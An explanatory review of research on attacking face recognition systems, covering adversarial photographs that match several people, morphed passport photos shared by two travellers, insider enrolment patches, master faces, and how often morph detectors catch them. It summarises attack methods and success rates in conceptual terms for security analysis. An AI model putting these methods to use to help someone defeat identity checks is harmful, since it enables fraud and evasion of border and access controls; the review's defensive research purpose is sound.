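Small-group matches occur even in a model that spreads faces evenly, so training models to limit dense regions, as Nazari suggests, would not prevent them. Nazari is still right that better alignment and stricter rounding of the threshold do not prevent them either.

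Nazari and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from an earlier experiment. They altered a photograph of Albert Einstein to match groups of one to ten random people on FaceNet, with five repetitions at each group size. Coverage fell as the group grew, and they concluded that the embeddings do not gather in one region of the space. But coverage would also fall if the embeddings were at right angles to each other, because at the experiment's threshold, a cosine of 0.44, one point can match at most five mutually perpendicular embeddings.

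### From a covering point to a photograph

Both studies turn a covering point into a picture by starting from an ordinary photograph, called the source face. An attacker who has the model can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would bring the photograph's embedding closer to the covering point. The attacker adjusts all the pixels slightly in the directions that help, then repeats the calculation, limiting how much each pixel can change from its original value. The photograph contains tens of thousands of numbers and the embedding only 512, so many changes that are individually hard to see can add up to a large shift in the embedding.

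The picture does not have to reach the covering point exactly. Let r be the cosine between the picture's embedding and the covering point. If the remaining error has no particular direction, the picture's cosine with each of N perpendicular members is about

r/√N

To match two people at ArcFace's strict threshold, the picture's embedding must be within about 59° of the covering point. For four people it must be within 44°, and for seven within 18°. Small groups are therefore easier to match, because a covering point is more likely to exist and the embedding can be farther from it.

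Measurements in a separate study, *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), fit this formula closely. The study presents MTADV, a method that alters a source photograph to reduce its average distance to several target photographs. It was tested on FaceNet, on InsightFace (a model trained with ArcFace's method) and on CurricularFace, whose training focuses increasingly on harder photographs. The table shows the measured distances converted to cosines. The prediction for two targets is the result for one target divided by √2.

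| Model | Cosine with one target | Predicted with each of two | Measured with each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| InsightFace | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| CurricularFace | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Real altered photographs thus behave almost exactly as the geometry of right angles predicts, at least for two people.

### One portrait and four Beatles

Nazari tried the whole procedure on ArcFace in the strictest configuration, with the four Beatles as the target group. A slightly altered photograph of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton matched all four, while still looking like Hinton to a human viewer. Altered photographs of two other AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, did the same. The cap on pixel changes was less than a third of the limit in Nazari's main image experiments.

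Nazari points out that these were favourable cases. With other source faces and a second target group, labelled "scientists", the images matched between 25% and 100% of the group, depending on the pairing and the cap. In a group of four, 25% would be one person, which is no better than ordinary impersonation. Nazari doesn't report how often random pairings of a source face and a group succeed, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

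The Beatles test also compared the altered portrait with the same four photographs that the search had used. A real system could have held different photographs, each with a cosine of, say, 0.7 to the attacker's photograph of the same man. If the four men's embeddings were at right angles to each other, even a perfect image would then have a cosine of only about 0.35 with each enrolled photograph, just below the threshold of 0.36. If the men resembled each other slightly, with an average cosine of 0.05 between them, that cosine would rise to about 0.40 and the attack could still work.

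### Matching some people while avoiding others

An attacker may want to pass as a member of staff without being flagged as someone on a watch list. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan tested this on FaceNet with random sets of people to match and people to avoid. They made ten attack faces from one source photograph. For each face, they searched for a point close to part of the first set and far from all of the second. The table shows average results for the ten faces together.

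| People to match | People to avoid | Matched by the images, of those to match | Matched by the points, of those to avoid | Matched by the images, of those to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 2,500 | 100% | 0.45% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 75% | 0% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 65% | 0.13% | 5.2% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 51% | 27% | 43% |

The 100% scores for ten people don't show that one face can match a group. Ten faces were available, so each needed to match only one person, which is repeated impersonation. The runs with 100 people to match are more informative. With no one to avoid, ten images matched 74 of the 100, or more than seven people each on average. This exceeds the limit of five perpendicular people, presumably because the method first sorts the targets into clusters of similar faces.

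Avoidance often failed when the researchers turned the points into images. With 100 people to match and 10 to avoid, the points matched none of the 10, but the images matched more than two of them on average. The search accepts a point even if it lies just outside an avoided person's matching region, so a small error in producing the image can put it inside that region. The same error matters less for a target when the point is well inside that target's matching region.

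The researchers reduced this problem by requiring a greater distance between the image and the people to avoid. With 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid, the images originally matched 55% of the first set and 30% of the second. Increasing the required distance by 3% lowered these figures to 42% and 3%, and increasing it by 6% lowered them to 34% and 0.4%. But 0.4% of 500 is still two people, and the attack would fail in a building where one alarm summons the police. An attacker with a short watch list and few targets is much more likely to succeed than these large tests suggest, as the first row of the table shows.

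### When the enrolled photograph is unknown

Wang and colleagues tested how much the success of MTADV depends on the attacker having the exact photograph on file. Using photographs from LFW and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, they made single images that each targeted two people. When the system held the photographs the attacker had used, every attack succeeded on all three models. The next table shows the success rates when the system held other photographs of the same people.

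| Model | One target | Two targets | FMR at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.7% | 88.5% | 1.2% |
| InsightFace | 93.2% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| CurricularFace | 94.9% | 91.8% | 4.4% |

Adding a second person lowered the attacker's success rate by 3 to 10 percentage points. The rates appear to count individual comparisons, so an image would match both people 78% to 84% of the time if their results were independent.

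Wang and colleagues used lenient thresholds in this experiment, set at the equal error rate, where the FMR and the FNMR are the same. The resulting FMRs were 12 to 62 times the 0.1% that Frontex recommends for border gates. On InsightFace, the threshold was a cosine of about 0.17. If an image has a cosine of 0.62 to each target's known photograph, and that photograph has a cosine of 0.7 to another photograph of the same target, the image would typically have a cosine of about 0.43 to the second photograph. That would pass easily at 0.17 but only narrowly at ArcFace's strict threshold of 0.36.

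Combining the two sources of error gives a rough limit for a realistic attack on people who do not resemble each other. Let g again be the cosine between the attacker's photograph and the enrolled one. The largest group is then about

N ≤ (r × g/t)²

With r = 0.87 (measured on InsightFace), g = 0.7 and t = 0.36, the result is 2.9, so the attacker could expect to match two people, compared with seven if both the image and the photographs were perfect. The figures come from different implementations of ArcFace, so the exact number matters less than the size of the drop.

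Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that used no photographs of the targets. They made an "average face" from photographs of 50 people and tested it on other people. It matched 0% to 7% of them on FaceNet, 3% to 24% on CurricularFace and 16% to 39% on InsightFace, depending on the photographs used. The thresholds are a more likely explanation for this difference than the paper's conclusion that FaceNet is more robust, because InsightFace's threshold accepted five times as many ordinary impostors as FaceNet's. For a very large group to share a match, the average cosine between its members must be about t². That was 0.03 at InsightFace's threshold and 0.17 at FaceNet's, so people had to be much more alike to share a match on FaceNet.

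### When the model is unknown

An attacker without access to the target model can prepare an image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This failed in an early experiment with many targets. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) altered single photographs to match as many people as possible. On one older model, the images matched 99% of people, including people whose photographs were not used to make them. On a model other than the one used to make them, the best success rate was 10%, against SphereFace. Unaltered photographs already matched 7% to 11% of people on SphereFace at the same threshold.

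MTADV can make one image that works on two models, with success rates of 92% to 94% against other photographs of the target. However, the attacker needs both models to make the image, and the experiment had only one target person, so it doesn't show that a group attack would carry over to an unknown system.

For two people, the evidence is stronger. Andrews and colleagues found that images made to match two people could still work on models not used to make them. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) trained an image generator against several face recognition models at once, then tested its pictures on other models, including three commercial services. The training rewards similarity to both the source face and the target, because earlier methods often lost the source person's identity when adding the target's. A small loss of similarity to the target allowed a large gain in similarity to the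 source. In one example on a commercial service, the altered picture scored 69% to 73% against three existing photographs of an employee and 70% against a new photograph of an outsider. The service's default threshold for a search was about 68%, so both people passed narrowly.

Attacks on one person have become very effective even without access to the recognition model. Kim et al. report a success rate above 93% against a commercial face comparison service at its default threshold. *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make realistic faces that several recognition models accept as a chosen person. Neither method targets several people at once, and Andrews et al. and Huang et al. target at most two. This work therefore does not measure how well a group attack without model access succeeds against three or more chosen people.

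There is a theoretical reason to expect such an attack to be possible. Whether a point matches a group depends only on the cosines between embeddings. Paik and colleagues used similarity scores from a recognition service to reconstruct the arrangement of its embeddings, up to an unknown rotation. Rotating the sphere leaves every cosine unchanged, so a covering point in the rotated copy corresponds to one in the original. Paik and colleagues used this to build master faces for unknown victims, but the same argument applies to a chosen group if the attacker has photographs of its members.

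### When the attacker has to face a camera

Nazari, Nazari and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tested altered portraits by feeding digital images into the model. At a real camera, the attacker would have to print the image, show it on a screen or wear the alteration. Printing and lighting would change the pixels, and the system might check whether a living person is present.

An experiment with a single target gives some idea of the difficulty. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) looked for one alteration that would work on several photographs of the same attacker, since pose and lighting vary between photographs. In one example, the alteration had to be about twice as large for two photographs as for one, and for three it was 4.5 times as large as for one and more visible. In a test with 100 people impersonating one another, the success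 rate fell with every photograph added.

Variation between captures would probably weaken a group attack more than an attack on one identity, because it lowers r, and the maximum group size N is proportional to the square of r. If the camera reduced r by 30%, the maximum N would fall by about half. Huang et al. avoid this problem by placing the altered picture in the system's records, where the attacker can match it with an unaltered face.

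## Can one enrolled photograph admit several people?

One enrolled photograph can often admit two people. In tests with a cooperating insider, a single record sometimes admitted larger groups, though less reliably with each person added. The crafted image is in the system's records, so everyone who uses it shows the camera their own face, with no disguise for a guard to notice and nothing for a liveness check to detect. The image has to pass inspection only once, at enrolment, and then works for as long as it stays on file.

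People who plan to share a record can also choose each other for their resemblance and supply good photographs of themselves, whereas an outsider who wants to pass as any member of staff has no control over who the staff are. But people sharing a record need an accomplice with the right to enrol.

### One passport, two travellers

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced this attack with a story about a wanted man who would be arrested if he used his own passport. A friend applies for a passport with a morph, a photograph that blends both their faces. The morph looks enough like the friend for a clerk to accept it, and the wanted man can then travel on the friend's passport. Andrews and colleagues credit the paper with showing that two commercial face verification systems were vulnerable to morphs.

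Ngan and Grother (2025) call a document issued with a morphed photograph a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in their NIST guidelines, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. Because the state made the document, a search for forgery would find nothing. The threat exists wherever applicants supply their own photographs. Nobody knows how common morphs are, and the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work.

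Clerks often fail to notice that a photograph blends two faces. At a workshop in May 2026, covered in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, the psychologist David Robertson described a study in which untrained viewers accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as photographs of the fraudster. Telling viewers about morphs beforehand improved their performance by only 10 percent, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living did no better than others. Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman, but consider blends of people of the same sex and similar age and race much harder to spot.

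### Three ways to make a shared photograph

Andrews and colleagues measured how often two random people could share a photograph. They took two frontal portraits of each of 993 people, one to stand for the picture available in advance and one for the later picture at the gate. They then drew 10,000 random pairings and obtained a shared image for each in three ways:

- Gallery search looks through 2.8 million photographs of real people for the one closest to both members of the pair.
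- Morphing locates landmarks in both portraits, warps the faces to their average shape and averages the colours.
- Inversion computes the midpoint between the two embeddings and draws a face for it, using a neural network trained to turn embeddings back into pictures.

An attack succeeded only if the image matched the later portraits of both people. The next table gives the success rates at an FMR of 0.1%. The search and the inversion used the smaller SENet model, which was also the first target. The second target was the larger SENet, which shared its weights with the first until the last stage of training. The third was LightCNN, which has a different design and partly different training data.

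| Method | Same model | Similar model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery search | 8.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Morphing | 37.2% | 44.0% | 66.4% |
| Inversion | 76.9% | 71.0% | 54.2% |

Inversion's success rate fell by less than a third on an unfamiliar model. Keeping the model secret therefore offers limited protection, especially since morphing doesn't need a model.

All three target models were tested on the same morphs, so differences in their acceptance rates reflect the models' own weaknesses. LightCNN accepted 66% of the morphs and the smaller SENet accepted 37%, although the two models reject nearly the same share of genuine pairs at this FMR. An operator who chose LightCNN for its slightly better accuracy would therefore have the model most vulnerable to morphs.

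If matches with the two people were independent, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% would mean that one stranger in a million matched both (0.1% × 0.1%), so a gallery of 2.8 million photographs should contain about three. Gallery search still did badly because such a stranger would usually match the advance portraits only narrowly and fail against the later ones. Andrews and colleagues estimate that a 50% success rate would take about a billion faces. One advantage of a gallery picture is that it is unaltered, so it has no traces of manipulation to find.

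A stricter threshold made the attacks succeed less often but did not stop them. At a false match rate of 0.01%, inversion succeeded for 40% of pairs on the same model and 21% on the different one. Morphing succeeded for 15% of pairs on the same model and 43% on the different one.

### How close the attacks came to the ideal

On controlled portraits, inversion matched both people in 77% of pairs, fairly close to the 95% for ideal midpoints. Andrews and colleagues did not test the three real methods on varied web photographs, where even ideal midpoints matched both people in only about 40% of pairs.

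Passport photographs are closer to the controlled case, since the rules require a plain, frontal, evenly lit portrait. Ageing makes the attack harder, however. The portraits in the experiment were taken between 1993 and 1996, whereas many passports are valid for ten years.

Random pairs also understate what real accomplices could achieve. When Andrews and colleagues counted only the more similar half of the pairs, the success rate of morphing on LightCNN rose from 66% to 77%. *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) found that face recognition systems accepted morphs of real lookalikes and of identical twins more often than ordinary morphs. For twins, this is weak evidence about morphing, since a system that cannot tell them apart will admit both on an unaltered photograph.

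The pictures from 2019 would probably not have fooled an expert. The morphs had ghostly double outlines, and the inverted faces lacked detail where the face met the background. Later generators have removed much of this weakness. In *Face Morphing* (2022), Hörmann, Kong and colleagues blended the faces of people of different sexes and ethnicities, and did not need frontal portraits. Recognition systems that are 92% to 100% accurate on ordinary tests were only 55% to 70% accurate at telling the morphs from the people blended into them. *Arc2Morph* (2026) makes morphs with Arc2Face, a generator that draws realistic faces from embeddings, and reports that they match or exceed landmark-based morphs in their potential to fool recognition systems. Earlier generated morphs had generally been less effective than landmark-based ones.

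### Better recognition has not helped

Mei Ngan of NIST compared recognition algorithms from five leading developers at the May 2026 workshop. The algorithms reject far fewer genuine pairs than they did in 2019, but their resistance to morphs has improved little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

NIST's method of measuring this vulnerability suggests a reason. Its *FATE MORPH* project page gives the share of morphs that match both contributors at a threshold set for an FMR of 0.01%. A better model places new photographs of a person closer to old ones. This reduces false rejections, but it also brings each contributor's live photograph closer to a morph made from an earlier picture. The improvement would protect against morphs only if operators used it to set a stricter threshold, which testing at a fixed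 FMR largely prevents.

### An insider who enrols for a group

Workplace systems often let people enrol themselves, so an insider has more freedom than a passport applicant does. In *UniID* (2024), Wu, Cheng and colleagues had the insider wear a printed patch during enrolment. The patch's pattern is computed to move the insider's embedding towards those of several outsiders. Afterwards the insider takes the patch off, and everyone in the group tries to enter barefaced under the insider's name.

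Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people who had used face recognition. About 85% said nobody had supervised their enrolment, and about half had uploaded their own photograph at least once. The sample is small, but it suggests that opportunities to enrol a doctored photograph are common outside passport offices.

A first trial used one insider and ten randomly chosen outsiders, with a separate patch for each of the 1,023 possible groups of outsiders. The model was ArcFace-18, a small, 18-layer version of ArcFace. The patches worked for 9 of the 10 single outsiders, 10 of the 45 pairs and 4 of the 120 groups of three. They failed for all 848 larger groups.

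Wu and colleagues then chose outsiders who resembled both the insider and each other, and improved how they computed and placed the patch. They repeated the test with 100 insiders each from LFW and CelebA. The table gives the share of attempts in which every outsider matched the stored image, first for LFW and then for CelebA. The second column applies the earlier limit on unrelated people, (g/t)², where g is the similarity between the photograph used to prepare the attack and the one that must match. Its first value assumes identical photographs (g = 1) and its second assumes g = 0.7.

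| Model (threshold) | Limit, g = 1 / 0.7 | 2 outsiders | 3 outsiders | 5 outsiders | 10 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (0.409) | 5 / 2 | 97% / 86% | 88% / 73% | 61% / 38% | 11% / 10% |
| Mobile-FaceNet (0.305) | 10 / 5 | 85% / 75% | 56% / 58% | 15% / 28% | 0% / 4% |
| ArcFace-18 (0.24) | 17 / 8 | 100% / 99% | 93% / 90% | 66% / 73% | 11% / 36% |
| ArcFace-50 (0.24) | 17 / 8 | 85% / 82% | 57% / 48% | 5% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
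| MagFace-18 (0.24) | 17 / 8 | 100% / 99% | 93% / 92% | 69% / 79% | 12% / 52% |
| MagFace-50 (0.24) | 17 / 8 | 85% / 77% | 50% / 35% | 6% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

UniID's average success rate fell from 87% for two outsiders to 11% for ten. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that it fell nearly to zero at ten. They did not run a new test, and their description fits only half the models. With CelebA faces, ten outsiders still got past MagFace-18 in 52% of attempts.

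### Why the success rate falls

The decline does not follow the limit on unrelated people. FaceNet was far more vulnerable to groups of five than ArcFace-50 and MagFace-50. If thresholds alone decided the outcome, FaceNet would have failed first, and the four models with a threshold of 0.24 would have resisted longest and equally well.

One reason is that Wu and colleagues chose people who resembled each other. At a threshold of 0.24, the limit disappears once the average cosine between members reaches 0.058 (an angle of about 87°). For FaceNet, the average must reach 0.167 (about 80°), but FaceNet also tends to place strangers closer together. Such groups are easy to find among the thousands of people in LFW or CelebA.

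With the geometric limit relaxed, the patch became the main obstacle. It covers a small part of the face, so it can move the embedding only so far from the insider's own. On ArcFace-50, the attack succeeded about half the time with three outsiders, or four people including the insider. If the four were unrelated, this would mean that the patched face reached a cosine of only about 0.48 with the ideal covering point. In a test on MagFace-18, roughly doubling the area of the patch raised the success rate for ten outsiders from 28% to 70%. (The main test gave 12% for what appear to be the same settings as the 28%, so the figures for large groups are rough.)

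The 18-layer models were easier to fool than the 50-layer ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the 18-layer models' simpler design and smaller training set, which make them worse at telling people apart. All four models used the same threshold, so the weaker ones probably had a higher FMR even before the attack. The threshold was also lenient, close to Nazari's lax setting for ArcFace (0.229) and well below the strict one (0.359).

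### The patch on unknown models and real faces

The insider will rarely have access to the model under attack, so the patch usually has to work on models that were not used to make it. On three such models, the average success rate was 96% with one outsider, 71% with two and 34% with three. The attack succeeded less often against two commercial systems, in 45% and 27% of attempts with two outsiders and in 20% and 12% with three.

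Wu and colleagues also printed the patches and tested the two commercial systems with 20 volunteers. One outsider got in under the insider's name 87% of the time on one system and 86% on the other, and two outsiders did so 41% and 47% of the time. With three or more, the success rate was at most 2%. The volunteers were all between 20 and 30 years old, and 15 of them were men, so they may have resembled each other more than a random group would.

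Printing the photograph moves the enrolled face farther from the intended point, and the outsiders' faces at the camera differ from the photographs used in preparation. An attack that admits three outsiders in a computer test can therefore easily admit only two at a real entrance, though three people, including the insider, would still share one record.

Chen and colleagues avoid the limit on group size by putting a patch on the face. In their attack, FIBA, the insider enrols while wearing the patch, and anyone who later wears the same patch can match the record. The patch replaces the features that the model relies on most, so its wearers' embeddings move close together. The attackers do not need to plan the group in advance or supply photographs. With patches made on one model, success rates on five others ranged from 52% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the photographs. At the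 same threshold, fewer than 2% of people without the patch matched. But everyone who uses the record has to wear a conspicuous patch at the gate, which UniID was designed to avoid.

### Morphs of three or more people

Ngan and Grother note that some software can blend any number of faces, but they consider two the most important case. NIST's morph evaluation reflects this by measuring vulnerability as a count of the morphs that both contributors match. An excerpt from another NIST publication says that several people, "if not all" who contributed to a morph, can use the same document, but it gives no success rate by number of contributors. The best measurements for larger groups therefore come from UniID, which alters one person's face instead of blending several.

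Even a perfect blend could match at most (g/t)² unrelated people, where g is the cosine between a person's advance and later photographs and t is the matching threshold. With g at 0.7 and t at ArcFace's strict threshold, the limit is three people. If the contributors resembled each other, with an average cosine of 0.20 between them, a blend of ten could match them all at the same threshold.

Human inspection is likely to further limit how many people one photograph can admit. The applicant has to look like the photograph, and in an equal blend of ten faces only a tenth comes from the applicant. A group could give the applicant's face more weight, but each of the others would then match less well.

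### A photograph that matches almost anyone

Amada and colleagues pursued the same idea without choosing the group. They mainly considered attacks at enrolment, where an attacker would register a slightly altered photograph of a real person so that the system would admit that person and many strangers.

The researchers' best-known figure, a 99% match rate, is for one of four models. The table combines results from both their photograph collections, for people whose faces were used to make the images and for other people.

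| Model | People matched by the original photographs | People matched by the altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 6–7% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 7–11% | 57–66% |
| VGG | 6–10% | 32–34% |
| InsightFace (trained with ArcFace's method) | 6–8% | 23–25% |

Amada and colleagues obtained these numbers with full access to each model and with the threshold set at the equal error rate. At that threshold, an ordinary photograph already matched at least 6% of strangers, around 60 times the rate that Frontex recommends for border gates. The results cover only half of the enrolment scenario, because they give the share of strangers who match but not whether the person in the original photograph still does.

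Amada and colleagues conclude that embeddings are more concentrated than researchers had assumed. The VGG2 result is convincing evidence for this, because a single point can match nearly everyone only if their embeddings lean towards one side of the sphere. The InsightFace result is weaker evidence, because its 25% match rate is only three to four times that of an unaltered photograph, and at such a lenient threshold a slight average resemblance is enough for one point to match a large group.

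### How often detectors catch a morph

The main defence against a morph submitted with an application is software that detects it. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph, usually for traces that blending leaves in the skin, iris or nostrils. A differential detector compares the photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate. NIST measures both types by their morph miss rate, the share of morphs they pass as genuine, and their false detection rate, the share of genuine photographs they flag as morphs.

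*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of single-image detectors. At a false detection rate of 1%, nearly all of them missed more than 88% of morphs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of a set made with the university's own morphing technique. Its miss rate rose by 49% when the same morphs were printed and scanned, as happens with postal applications.

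Results over the next five years followed the pattern of that exception. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1% if they had trained on examples from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, they could catch well below 40%. Differential detectors were more consistent, with the best catching 72% to 90% across different kinds of software. They rely more on conflicting identities than on traces of editing, so a new blending method is less likely to evade them.

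The most recent figure is similar. At a workshop in May 2026, Ngan said a leading differential detector catches about 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred. NIST has also added two kinds of morph made with diffusion models to its test. Kiran Raja, who studies morphing at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, told the same workshop that diffusion morphs are the hardest to detect.

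Even a false detection rate of 1% creates a lot of work. Suppose a gate handles a million travellers, and one in 10,000 carries a morph. The detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest travellers, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. NIST's summary table, last updated in January 2026, uses a stricter false detection rate of 0.3%, which would still mean about 3,000 false alarms. Ngan suggests first running detectors in the background, so that staff can investigate flagged cases afterwards without stopping travellers.

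A morphed photograph can also be much easier to detect when the criminal uses the document than when the accomplice, its official holder, does. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes a differential detector that morphs the images again and measures how their similarity changes. On one set of morphs, its equal error rate was 1.1% when the criminal faced the camera and 11% when the accomplice did. On an easier set, the best version of the detector had an error rate of about 0.1% in both cases.

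Taking the photograph under supervision would keep most morphs out, because applicants could no longer submit their own files. *Ghost Attack* (2026) tests a way to interfere with the capture by using an old optical illusion to mix a second face into the camera's view. Detectors trained on digital morphs missed 16% to 61% of the resulting pictures. But few of the pictures matched both people, even at lenient thresholds with a false match rate of 1% or 5%, so the method does not yet reliably produce a photograph that two people can share.

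## Can a few faces match a large share of a population?

A few faces can match a large share of a population on some older models. Nine crafted faces have matched more than 40% of the people in LFW when the attacker had the model. On newer models, the figure has often been below 10%. An attacker who does not have the model gains far less. In the strongest experiment so far, such attacks succeeded roughly two to ten times as often as ordinary photographs.

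Researchers have argued about these master faces since 2020, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they ran their tests. Only some studies gave the attacker access to the model. Some tested FaceNet and others tested its successors, at thresholds that were not always comparable.

### From fingerprints to faces

The idea began with fingerprints. Many phones have a small sensor that reads only part of a fingertip, so it captures less detail to distinguish the owner. Roy, Memon and Ross showed in 2017 that a single artificial fingerprint template could match many users. Bontrager and colleagues then produced fingerprint images with this property, known as MasterPrints.

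Latent variable evolution uses an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The search tries many lists, keeps those whose pictures score best, and varies them to produce the next round. Every candidate looks like a real fingerprint because the generator can produce almost nothing else.

Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, applied the method to whole faces, using the face generator StyleGAN. ("Wolf" is an older term for a sample that matches many enrolled people.) They scored each generated face x by its average similarity to the n people in a photograph collection:

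F(x) = (s(x, e₁) + … + s(x, eₙ)) / n

They preferred average similarity to a count of matches because early candidates may match nobody, and if every candidate scores zero, the search has no direction. But if s is the cosine similarity, F(x) equals x · ē, where ē is the average of all the embeddings. A perfect search would then end at the centre of the population, which may not be the point that matches the most people.

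The best face from this search still matched 30% to 35% of the people in a subset of LFW. A second face, made from a collection of selfie-like phone pictures, matched 12% to 20% of the people in that collection and 7% to 12% of those in LFW. The thresholds were lax, with a false match rate (FMR) of 1% to 3%, so an ordinary photograph would also have matched about that share of people.

These results came from the model used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the two faces on three other models and two collections, which gives twelve combinations. The attack worked in one of them, against a model trained partly on the same photographs as the search model.

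Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, running the search on two models or two collections at once to find faces that would work more widely. Some combinations helped, while others pulled the search in conflicting directions. The team also printed master faces on plain and photo paper and displayed them on a laptop. These copies generally still matched, although none of the systems checked for a living person. Most later studies tested only digital files.

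### Nine faces for 5,749 people

Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched directly for the face with the most matches. A match count doesn't show how to change a face to get more matches, so they used a search method suited to long lists of numbers and trained a small neural network alongside it to predict which candidates were worth testing.

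The search used 4,038 people from LFW, and the resulting face was tested on the other 1,711. One face matched 16.6% of the new people on FaceNet, 17.6% on SphereFace and 21.6% on Dlib, a popular open-source model. These shares are almost the same as for the people used in the search, so the faces were not merely fitted to those individuals. The thresholds for FaceNet and SphereFace were set to target a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, and Dlib ran at its recommended threshold.

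Even without a guided search, the best of thousands of randomly generated faces matched 5% to 10% of the new people, depending on the model. A false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% is an average over many pairs, so a few faces can match a much larger share of people.

Coverage on this scale is evidence of dense regions, unlike the small-group matches in Nazari's joint-threshold test. At a cosine threshold of 0.44, which Nazari and colleagues later used for FaceNet, a face can match hundreds of people only if their average similarity to each other is at least about 0.2, compared with about 0.05 for random people in LFW. Many of the master faces looked elderly. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that white men over 60 vary less than younger ones, so one face can match more of them.

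To cover more people, the researchers removed everyone the first face had matched, searched again among the rest, and repeated this until they had nine faces. Together, the nine matched 43.82% of LFW's 5,749 people on FaceNet, 44.15% on SphereFace and 63.92% on Dlib. This time they searched and scored on the same people, but the results for single faces suggest this made little difference on these models.

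The number nine came from a test without images. On Dlib, the researchers sorted the embeddings into nine clusters, whose centres covered about 92% of the people. Producing faces that the model would place at those centres was much harder. The researchers trained a network to draw a face for each centre, but the detector recognised only two of the nine pictures as faces, and the best picture matched about 2% of the people.

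### Higher figures at different thresholds

Nazari and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the pixels of an existing photograph, as in their attacks on small groups. They divided LFW into nine clusters, searched for a good point in each, and altered a picture of Albert Einstein to approach each point. All nine altered pictures still looked like Einstein. On FaceNet, they matched 58.5% of the people with one source photograph and 57.27% in the other reported result.

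The attack also worked on people who were not used to create the faces. Ten faces made to match a group of 2,500 people matched 60.2% of that group and 56.9% of another 2,500 people. Eighty faces covered more than 90% of LFW.

Nazari later reported 49.957% for nine images on the same model. The table compares the nine-face results on older models.

| Study | Model | Threshold | People matched |
|---|---|---|---|
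| Shmelkin and colleagues | FaceNet | FMR of about 0.1% | 43.82% |
| Shmelkin and colleagues | SphereFace | FMR of about 0.1% | 44.15% |
| Shmelkin and colleagues | Dlib | Recommended setting | 63.92% |
| Nazari and colleagues | FaceNet | Cosine 0.44, aimed at an FMR of 0.1% | 57.27–58.5% |
| Nazari | FaceNet | FMR of about 0.3% | 49.957% |
| Nazari | FaceNet | No false matches in the LFW test | 34.7% |

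The rows do not show which search is best, because the thresholds differ. Nazari and colleagues set their 2023 threshold using 1,100 impostor pairs. At an FMR of 0.1%, only about one of those pairs should match, so one or two unusually similar pairs could shift the threshold considerably. Their threshold, a cosine of 0.44, is looser than the 0.49 that accepted about 0.3% of impostor pairs in Nazari's later test of the same model. The 2023 threshold may well have accepted several times the intended share of impostors, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies prepared the photographs differently.

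Nazari presents the 49.957% as an improvement on the 43.82%, but it also comes from a looser threshold. At the stricter threshold, the same method reached 34.7%, below the earlier result. Which method scored highest matters little for security, since all three studies found that nine faces could match at least a third of LFW on FaceNet.

### Newer models in the attacker's hands

The models in that table date from 2017 or earlier. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) tested the 2021 attack on MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace, all of which use angular margins. The attacker again had the model, and the target FMR was again 0.1%. The best sets of nine faces matched 8.6% of LFW on MagFace, and 7.3% and 6.4% on the two ElasticFace versions. Nine ordinary faces would match at most about 0.9%, so the attack still multiplied the attacker's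 chances by seven to ten.

Those figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers searched and scored on the same people. In another experiment, they used photographs from four ethnic groups, mixed in proportion to the world's population, and held some people out for testing. FaceNet's coverage hardly changed, going from 72.6% on the people used in the search to 70.0% on those held out. ElasticFace's fell from about 14% to between 6% and 7%. When a model's dense regions are weaker, a search has less general structure to exploit and adapts more to the particular people it uses.

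The large difference in coverage between FaceNet and ElasticFace in this experiment came mainly from their different thresholds. FaceNet's threshold accepted about 4% of impostor pairs, so nine ordinary faces could have matched up to 36% of the people. ElasticFace's accepted about 0.3%, so nine ordinary faces could have matched up to 2.7%. The crafted faces therefore matched about twice as many new people as ordinary faces would on FaceNet, and a little over twice as many on ElasticFace.

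Friedlander and colleagues also attacked systems that compare the three-dimensional shape of faces. On two such systems, nine master faces matched 40% to 50% of the people in a collection of only 116. This is weaker evidence than the results for photographs because the collection was small and the systems, at the thresholds used, accepted 3.6% and 0.9% of impostor pairs.

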